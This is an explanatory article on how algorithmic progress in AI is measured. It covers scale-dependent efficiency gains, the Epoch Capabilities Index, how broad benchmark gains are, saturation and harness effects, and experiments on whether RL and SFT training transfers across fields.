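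Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper, because growth could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated. If the factor of nine applies to the logarithmic growth rate, 2.8x a year becomes about 1.1x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is less vulnerable to the objection, since it estimates k within Meta's model families and lets every model have its own b, but it still applies Meta's k to other developers' models.

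In February 2026 Ho gave a personal best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. His guess includes post-training, which the published estimates don't fully capture, and he admits that his numbers might change from one day to the next. Over five years, the range compounds to between 32x and more than 300 million x.

Ho also doubts whether 10x a year makes sense as a rate of invention. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, should be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Better data could account for a lot of it. A few old inventions may also have become more valuable as training runs have grown.

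### Gains that grow with compute

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from the scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. They trained Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar sizes, all on the same collection of web text. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. For each design, they kept the runs that got the lowest loss for their compute and fitted a curve:

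L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is now training compute, and A is a constant. The 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain however good the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Because the two exponents differ, the Transformer's efficiency gain depends on scale. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute shows that the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. This fits the reported gains of 7.9x and 29x at two levels of loss. The LSTM needs roughly 100 times as much compute to reach the lower loss, and the gain there is 3.7 times as large.

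By contrast, the Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. So the later improvements to its components shift the curve without making it much steeper, at least at the sizes tested.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide extra compute between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers recommended spending most of it on a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.4 times as large but would train on only 1.9 times as much text. A 2022 paper showed that the two should grow at about the same rate, so each would increase a little over threefold. Following the old advice does little harm in small runs, but in large ones it leaves the model with too little text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the correction saves rather than measuring it by experiment.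 The saving is less than 10x for most of the range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

These two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale, so everything else contributes only about 2.6x. That remainder is the product of a measured 1.33x for the newer Transformer components and 2x, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts networks. The 3,360-fold total works out to about 2.1x a year over the 11 years to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000x for the same period, which is 6.5 times as much. The unexplained difference may come from data or from many small changes that nobody tested.

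The total depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the runs used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷, while the conclusions apply to runs of up to about 10²³. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in each direction. If the curves still have to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17x to 2.16 million. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x, about twice the current figure. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in every variation, so that finding is much less sensitive to these assumptions than the total is.

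The measured gap between Transformers and LSTMs may also partly reflect tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's scaling curve steeper, which would shrink the gap at every large scale. Nobody is likely to check, because that would take a frontier-sized budget for a design the field has abandoned.

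Mixture-of-experts networks could shift the result in the other direction. A reader commenting on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* argues that many studies understate their benefit. At equal compute, these networks need very different amounts of text per active weight from ordinary Transformers, so a study that trains both on the same schedule will miss part of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of scaling these networks, which fall outside the study period, may also be scale-dependent.

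Scale dependence makes it harder to extrapolate historical rates of algorithmic progress. Suppose that developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time and no new ideas. Its efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2x relative to an ordinary Transformer. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who saw only the 63% might think that researchers were making steady discoveries. Forethought regards the importance of scale-dependent advances as weak evidence that inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress is invalid.

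Recent evidence doesn't fit very well with the idea that growing compute drives most of the measured progress, which would mean progress should slow when training runs stop growing. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely cause. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in December Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, even though Grok 4 had used about five times that limit a year earlier. ITBear reports that Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. However, the 10²⁶ FLOP limit doesn't show how fast Anthropic's own training runs have grown, and Kaplan stresses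 that the company still needs a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

### Measuring a gain with compute held fixed

A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing can reasonably count the extra value that growth gives to older advances. It would be a mistake to count it when software improves while compute stays roughly constant, as in a software intelligence explosion, where AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a way to measure the gain that would remain without compute growth. The numbers in the example are invented.

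An AI company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms. Davidson guesses that companies usually calculate the year's efficiency gain as follows. They take the performance of the 2026 model and use the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms to find how much compute those would need to match it. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is

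10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3x

The comparison takes place at the 2026 model's level of performance, so it includes any benefit that the new algorithms got from the larger training run. To remove that benefit, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 budget. It would then find how much compute the 2025 algorithms need to match this smaller model. If they need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is

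(2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5x

The usual method gives a figure a third higher, about 3.3x a year instead of 2.5x. Over five years of constant compute, a forecaster who used the higher figure would expect a total gain of about 410x instead of 98x.

Davidson nevertheless thinks the bias is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. An advance inflates the figure only until the next measurement, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The advance then becomes part of the older algorithms, so any further benefit it gets from larger training runs goes to both sides of the comparison.

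With the invented numbers, using quarters instead of a full year reduces the overestimate from 33% to about 7%, assuming that advances arrive evenly through the year and compute triples at a steady rate. In each quarter, the company gets a quarter of the year's new algorithms, and they benefit from a quarter of the year's growth in compute (on a logarithmic scale). The excess in each quarter is therefore a sixteenth of the annual excess, and the four quarters add up to a quarter of it.

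This argument depends on a guess about what companies do internally, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it. It also gives little reason for confidence in the estimates outsiders use. Gundlach and colleagues compare Transformers with a design from before 2017, so their total includes all the benefit the Transformer has gained from years of growth in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single k for frontier models across several years. If newer methods have made the curve steeper, the equation will count some of the benefit of larger training runs as a rise in b.

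Davidson's smaller model would also be useful for measuring breadth. Once a company had trained it, scoring it on many separate benchmarks would take little extra compute. If the company also had a scaling curve for the older algorithms on each benchmark, it could calculate the efficiency gain for every task at the same compute and see how well a single rate described them all.

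## Measuring gains across many benchmarks

Davidson's comparison requires new training runs at a matched budget, which only an AI company could afford at the frontier. Outsiders usually have only a table of benchmark scores. From it they can estimate an advance's coverage, meaning the share of tested abilities it improves and how evenly it improves them. Coverage is only a proxy for breadth, because the benchmarks aren't a random sample of all the tasks people do.

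### From a table of scores to an estimate of breadth

A forecaster first chooses the benchmarks, ideally before seeing any results, because anyone who chooses afterwards can leave out the tests that showed no improvement. The forecaster then groups the benchmarks by the ability they test, such as mathematics, programming or vision, and compares a model that has the advance being studied with one that lacks it but is otherwise the same. Such pairs are scarce. Two successive commercial models differ in data, size and much else, so the gap between their scores reflects many advances at once.

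In an invented example, two advances each raise scores on five benchmarks by an average of 6 percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain from advance A | Gain from advance B |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 7 | 24 |
| Programming | 5 | 6 |
| Legal analysis | 6 | 0 |
| Reading long documents | 6 | 0 |
| Locating photographs | 6 | 0 |
| **Mean** | 6 | 6 |
| **Median** | 6 | 0 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.6 | 9.3 |
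| **Mean without the largest gain** | 5.75 | 1.5 |

The two advances have the same mean, but the other three summary rows show that A helps by a similar amount everywhere, while B helps mostly in mathematics. The last row is especially useful to forecasters because it indicates what to expect on a task that doesn't resemble the best case.

Grouping benchmarks by ability matters because some abilities have far more benchmarks than others. Suppose someone adds three more mathematics contests to the table, and each advance gains as much on each of them as on the first. A's mean rises to 6.4 points and B's to 12.75, so B looks about twice as good as A although neither advance has changed. Averaging the four contests into a single mathematics score before averaging across abilities brings both means back to 6.

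Random error can also make a broad advance look narrow. On a test of 100 questions, a model that answers about half correctly has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 7, so a gain of 6 points on one test could easily be luck. If all five benchmarks are this small, a forecaster who counts only clear improvements will count none for A and one for B, and conclude that B is the broader advance. A's five results are much more convincing together, since their mean has a standard error of only about 3.

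The same gain in percentage points can also represent different amounts of improvement, depending on the starting score. A rise from 50% to 56% removes about an eighth of a model's errors, while a rise from 93% to 99% removes six-sevenths of them. Statisticians often compare changes in percentages using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. By that measure, the second rise is about eight times as large as the first.

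### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put many benchmarks on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, now combines 41 of them. It uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b is

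score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which the paper also used to derive its annual efficiency gains. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for C shows that going from 20% to 80% takes 2 ln 4 / α points of capability, which is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark separates similar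 models better, but over a narrower range of capability.

Models tested on different sets of benchmarks can be compared through the benchmarks they share. Suppose an old model scored 70% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, the easy benchmark's difficulty is 8.5 points below the old model's capability, and the hard one's is 13.9 points above it. A newer model was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 13.9 points above the old model's capability. The newer model should therefore score about 90% on the easy benchmark.

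In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities and difficulties. The original paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. It found the values that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale while flattening the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI score has meaning only relative to other scores, so a model at 160 is half as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 was beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

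In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) replaced this single best fit with a range of plausible values for every quantity. The new method draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each reasonably consistent with the data. A model's ECI is its average capability over these draws, and Epoch AI publishes it with an interval that contains the middle 90% of the drawn values. One can compare two models by counting the draws in which each has the higher capability. The new method also drops the penalty on extreme capabilities, estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes less noise when scores are close to 0% or 100%. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range give little information about how capable the model is.

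The revision improves the estimate of a model's overall level, but the index still gives each model a single capability score. A model with very uneven abilities could have a narrow interval, because the interval shows only how precisely the overall level is measured. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

The residuals, the differences between actual scores and the formula's predictions, also give information about breadth. In the original paper, a single capability number for each model predicted most scores quite well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench. Google's Gemini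 models tended to show the reverse.

### One general component and one called "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then the one that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Each weighted sum is called a component. If the abilities behind the benchmarks were unrelated, no single component would capture much more variation than the others.

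The first component captured about half of the variation. All of its weights were positive, and the twelve largest were fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. Researchers who study human intelligence call this pattern a positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a strong positive manifold among 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025.

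The second component was much smaller than the first, and barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, operating a computer or running a simulated factory, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as a description of Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The remaining components looked like noise.

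The general component reflects this set of tests, and at least seven of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights involve mathematics or writing code. An advance confined to those fields would therefore register as a gain in general capability. Missing data may also make the scores look more uniform than they are. Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which could hide a model's unexpected strength or weakness.

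### Correlated scores without a common cause

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce this result. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and a developer must do unrelated work to improve each one. Developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores look roughly the same as in the deep world.

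A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that two abilities have nothing to do with each other, but developers raise both by 10 points a year. Individual models stray from each trend by about 3 points, independently for the two abilities. Among models released evenly over six years, the variance due to the trend is 60² / 12, or 300, and the variance due to straying is 3², or 9. The correlation between the two abilities is then

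300 / (300 + 9) ≈ 0.97

Among models released within a single year, the trend contributes a variance of only 10² / 12, or 8.3, and the correlation falls to 0.48, all of which still comes from differences in release date.

Real correlations have this weakness. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories (its analysis notes swap these two numbers, apparently by mistake). The small gap seems to favour the deep world, but some of the benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Limiting the comparison to models released within a few months of each other would help, although a company with more compute than its rivals might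 still lead on everything for unrelated reasons.

Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and without a similar effort in advanced mathematics, its models weren't exceptional at it. Heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though the benefits of that data might still spread widely. A new benchmark of an unusual ability could help settle the question if scores on it followed the general component. But outsiders can't see the training data, so it is hard for them to know which abilities are unusual.

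These two worlds lead to different forecasts even when the index rises at the same rate. In the deep world, progress on current benchmarks should carry over to tasks that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, the field's progress can be broad even though each advance is narrow and has to be paid for separately. Capabilities would keep rising across the board as long as companies could fund all of these advances, and a fall in investment would slow progress on all of them. A forecaster who wants to know how broad one advance is therefore needs to compare performance with and without it, because a correlation between finished models can't replace that comparison.

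### Uneven gains from reasoning training

Reasoning training comes closest to such a comparison, because for a while companies offered similar models with and without it. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that it brought large gains in mathematics and science and almost none on GeoBench, which looks more like advance B in the invented table than advance A. Even so, Epoch AI reports that the frontier of the general index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster can't tell from the index how much of the extra progress reached tasks like GeoBench.

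Time horizons show a similar acceleration. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months (about 3.3x a year), but models from 2024 and 2025 suggest a doubling about every three and a half months (more than 10x a year). METR's tasks are all in software, where AI companies have concentrated their efforts, so the acceleration might be limited to that field. The post responds that the ECI sped up at about the same time, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because so many of the ECI's benchmarks also test programming and mathematics.

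In July 2025 METR made rougher estimates of time horizons in other fields. Models could handle science questions, contest mathematics and programming tasks that take people about 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

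These results distinguish between a field being behind and a field improving slowly, which have different implications for timelines. A field that is 40 to 100 times behind needs between 5.3 and 6.6 doublings to catch up. At one doubling every four months, that takes about two years, so computer use lagged by a fixed and fairly short delay. At 0.6 doublings a year, it would take 9 to 11 years. The shorter delay seems plausible in hindsight. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for the company's previous model. However, OSWorld 2.0 doesn't measure time horizons, so it can't confirm the two-year estimate.

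### Separate indices for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also calculates domain indices, which apply the same approach to benchmarks from one field. It scales them to match the general index, so a mathematics index of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a general ECI of 164. Astra's record mathematics score of 170 is 4 points above its general score, and its software score of 164 is 2 points below. Fable 5.1's software score of 167 is 3 points above both its general score and Astra's software score. On a benchmark of middling difficulty for both models, that software lead would put Fable 5.1 about 6 percentage points ahead if scores rose as slowly with capability as they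 do on WeirdML, or 16 if they rose as quickly as on ARC-AGI.

Anthropic's models have long shown this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better in software than their general scores implied. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since it was less than a point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A domain index can be based on as few as two benchmarks, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

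Other collections of tests give somewhat different results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scored Astra and Fable 5.1 equally, at 62, on its index of coding agents. Astra led OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7 points on the same index, but its gains were quite uneven even within coding. It gained 19 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 8 on questions about existing software, but lost 4 on a third test.

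Domain indices can miss unevenness that all models share, because Epoch AI judges difficulty by how other AI models perform rather than by how people do. If every company adopted an advance that greatly improved mathematics but did nothing for identifying where photographs were taken, each model's mathematics index would still sit near its general index, because the two are scaled to line up. The indices are good at showing how Claude differs from GPT, but a forecaster interested in general capability also needs to know where both fall short of people.

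### Checking the indices against real work

Hong (2026), in Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on the ECI. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

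Few benchmarks would detect the faults that Hong describes. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that letting models grade each other would have hidden some of the problem. All the tasks came from one research organisation, so the trial covers a much narrower range of work than the ECI does. It is evidence that models with equal index scores can differ considerably in usefulness, but weaker evidence about how models would do in a hospital or a law firm.

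Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) cover more fields in *GDPx*, with a benchmark that spans eleven, including law, finance, biology and chip design. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. This makes sense for predicting AI companies' revenue, but general capability includes those jobs too. The best model scored just 12%. Because the benchmark was designed to be difficult, this doesn't show whether models are weak in all eleven fields or simply haven't reached the level where their scores would start to rise.

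### Training towards benchmarks, saturation and easy scoring

AI companies know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and can train on similar material. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI may overestimate some models' capabilities for this reason, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train this way more aggressively. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI limits this second problem by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards, but neither step corrects for training aimed at the benchmarks.

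Gains across many benchmarks are weaker evidence of broad progress than one might expect. When Google launched Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led. A company that prepares separately for nineteen tests will improve on all nineteen, and in a table of results this looks the same as one broad advance. The best safeguard is a test that developers haven't seen, and trials like Hong's are valuable partly because they provide one.

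Saturation, when models approach the maximum score, can make a broad advance look narrow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. The next advance can add at most 2 points to the FrontierMath score and almost nothing to the others, however much it improves the underlying abilities. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 98% to 99% takes about 3.3 points of ECI, compared with about 0.2 for going from 50% to 51%. That 3.3-point gain is larger than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. Forecasters should leave saturated benchmarks out of the count instead of recording them as cases where the advance didn't help.

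New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero, their scores reveal little about how difficult the benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says it probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. An advance may bring models much closer to solving such a test without changing their scores.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its attempts. EconoTimes (2026), a news site, reports that Astra's 99.9% came from a run with an adapter for the provider's own system. With the benchmark's standard harness, the same model scored 62.7%. Someone comparing two models that used different harnesses could mistake a 37-point gap like this for an algorithmic advance.

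The hardest bias to remove comes from choosing tasks that are easy to score. The ECI requires a score between 0 and 1 for every result, so it leaves out benchmarks such as WebDev Arena that rank models by their wins against each other. Mathematics and programming suit it well because a computer can check the answers, and reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a computer can score. Recent training methods therefore often bring the largest gains on the tasks that are easiest to measure, so measured coverage will tend to exceed true breadth.

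Suppose a computer can check the answers on 80% of the benchmarks in a collection, but can check only 30% of the work people do. An advance adds 10 points on checkable tasks and 1 point on everything else. The average gain on the benchmarks is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1, or 8.2 points. Weighted by the work people do, the gain is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 points. This correction requires the separate gains for each group, because the 3.7 can't be calculated from the 8.2 alone. A forecaster who reports the separate gains can make the correction and debate whether 30% is the right share.

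## Testing whether a gain transfers to other tasks and fields

Researchers who control a model's training can test for transfer, meaning that improving the model at one kind of task also improves it at others. A table of finished models' scores can't show this, because the scores could have risen either from one broad advance or from developers preparing for each test individually. Methods can also transfer, as AlphaGo's did from Go to chess, but that has to be tested separately.

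### One training field, many tests

In a controlled transfer experiment, researchers train several copies of one model, each on data from a single field. They then test the copies and the original on new problems from the training field, on related tasks and on distant ones. The tests should include things the original could already do, such as following instructions, because training can damage those abilities.

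It isn't obvious what makes a test distant from the training task. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) increased the distance by removing one shared feature at a time. They trained a small model on 64 programming problems with solutions in Python. In the nearest test, the model had to solve the same problems in C++. The next test used the same problems retold as different stories, followed by different problems that needed the same kind of algorithm, and finally programming problems chosen without regard to the original 64.

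A transfer ratio summarises the results of such an experiment. The simplest version is

T = (average gain on untrained tasks) / (gain on the trained task)

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model with 7 billion weights in five simulated environments. Reinforcement learning (RL) on household chores in a text game called ALFWorld raised the model's success rate there from 26.6% to 92.0%, a gain of 65.4 points. In the other four environments, its score changed by +5.7 points for online shopping, −1.6 for answering questions with a search engine, +2.5 for a crafting game and +5.9 for a grid world. These four changes average 3.1 points, so T is 3.1 / 65.4, or about 0.05.

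An average can hide losses on individual tasks. When Xi and colleagues trained the same model on the search-engine questions instead, T was about 0.40, the highest of the five, but success at household chores fell by almost 10 points.

T also compares points on different tests, which may not be equally hard to earn. Another version of the ratio avoids this by dividing the gain on a test by the gain that training for that same test would have produced. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, provide the necessary figures. They trained copies of a 4-billion-weight model by RL on 5,000 problems from one of four fields. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

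| Training field | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training produced 94% of the gain that mathematics training did on the mathematics test (24.2 / 25.7), but mathematics training produced only 12% of the gain that logic training did on the logic test (9.0 / 76.6). The simple ratio, which divides the gain on the other subject's test by the gain on the trained subject's test, does not show this asymmetry because it is 0.32 for logic training and 0.35 for mathematics training.

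### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, and trained it on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate full solutions written by a larger model. In RL, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right.

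| Test | Original | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two versions had fairly similar scores in mathematics, but SFT made the model much worse at following instructions, while RL did not make it worse on any of these tests. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models, and those trained with RL again transferred better.

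They summarise transfer with an index based on percentage gains over each starting score. By this index, the RL model's average gain on the other reasoning tests was 79.6% of its gain in mathematics. Most of this comes from ACPBench, where the score rose by 511% because it started so low. The other three reasoning tests rose by between 7% and 37%, and without ACPBench the index would be about 15%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same starting model on ACPBench with different settings and got 54.3 instead of 10.7. So the starting model could probably already do most of the planning that ACPBench tests, and training mainly got it to answer in a way the test accepted.

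Dividing by a small gain can also inflate the index. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored 741.5% even though it got worse at programming. Its mathematics average had risen by less than 5 points, so almost any gain elsewhere was large by comparison. The simple ratio of percentage-point gains is less easily distorted. With ACPBench excluded, the RL model gained 9.5 points on the other reasoning tests and 26.1 in mathematics. This gives a T of about 0.37, which is real transfer but much less than the index suggests.

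### Which fields benefit from training elsewhere

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also varied the training field, using six: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do) and questions about tables. For each field, they used RL to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose whichever field the model had trained on, at least on the easier tests. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose very little unless the model had trained on that field. Yang and colleagues later found much the same split with a different model, which makes it one of the firmer results in this literature.

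The likely explanation is pre-training. The web has a lot of mathematics, code and science, so the starting model has already learned much about them, and RL in any field may teach it to use that knowledge. Its training data included few logic grids, so it has less knowledge to use on them. Transfer would then depend on the starting model as much as on the training method.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues also trained on all six fields at once. The mixed model did about as well in each field as the model that specialised in it, and sometimes better, so the fields hardly interfered with one another. But the order can matter when a model is trained on one field at a time. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science and then mathematics lost 12.9 points on the science test.

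Training that produces a larger gain in one field can also transfer less to others. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on only the difficult problems in a mathematics set, scores were 5.9 points higher on a competition exam than after training on the full set, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of basic programming.

A computer can check answers in all of these fields, but not in most work. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) examined transfer between the two kinds of task. It scored answers to open-ended requests with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Open-ended answers improved fully only when training used both a reward model and open-ended requests. If this holds for larger models, a forecaster shouldn't expect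 progress in mathematics to spread to essay writing or business advice without further training aimed at those tasks.

### Is reinforcement learning really broader?

Several 2026 experiments show that the difference in how well RL and SFT generalise depends on how researchers run the comparison. Earlier results from Huan and colleagues could be read as showing that RL produces general skills while SFT produces memorisation.

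Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the weak transfer from SFT by training a model for one pass through about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. They then continued for eight passes. Scores in several other fields fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they had started. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and even instruction-following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Testing only after the first pass would have measured the model near its worst. However, the fully trained model was more willing to comply with harmful requests, a loss that a test of reasoning alone would not detect.

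The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that RL typically uses eight attempts at each problem, while SFT often uses a single solution. When they trained SFT on as many attempts as RL, including wrong ones, it transferred about as well as RL, and slightly better with the best mixture of sources. But 90% of that mixture came from the model they had already trained with RL, so SFT was partly copying the results of RL.

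RL can damage other abilities as well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models by RL on the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had used. The changes were often in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
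| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

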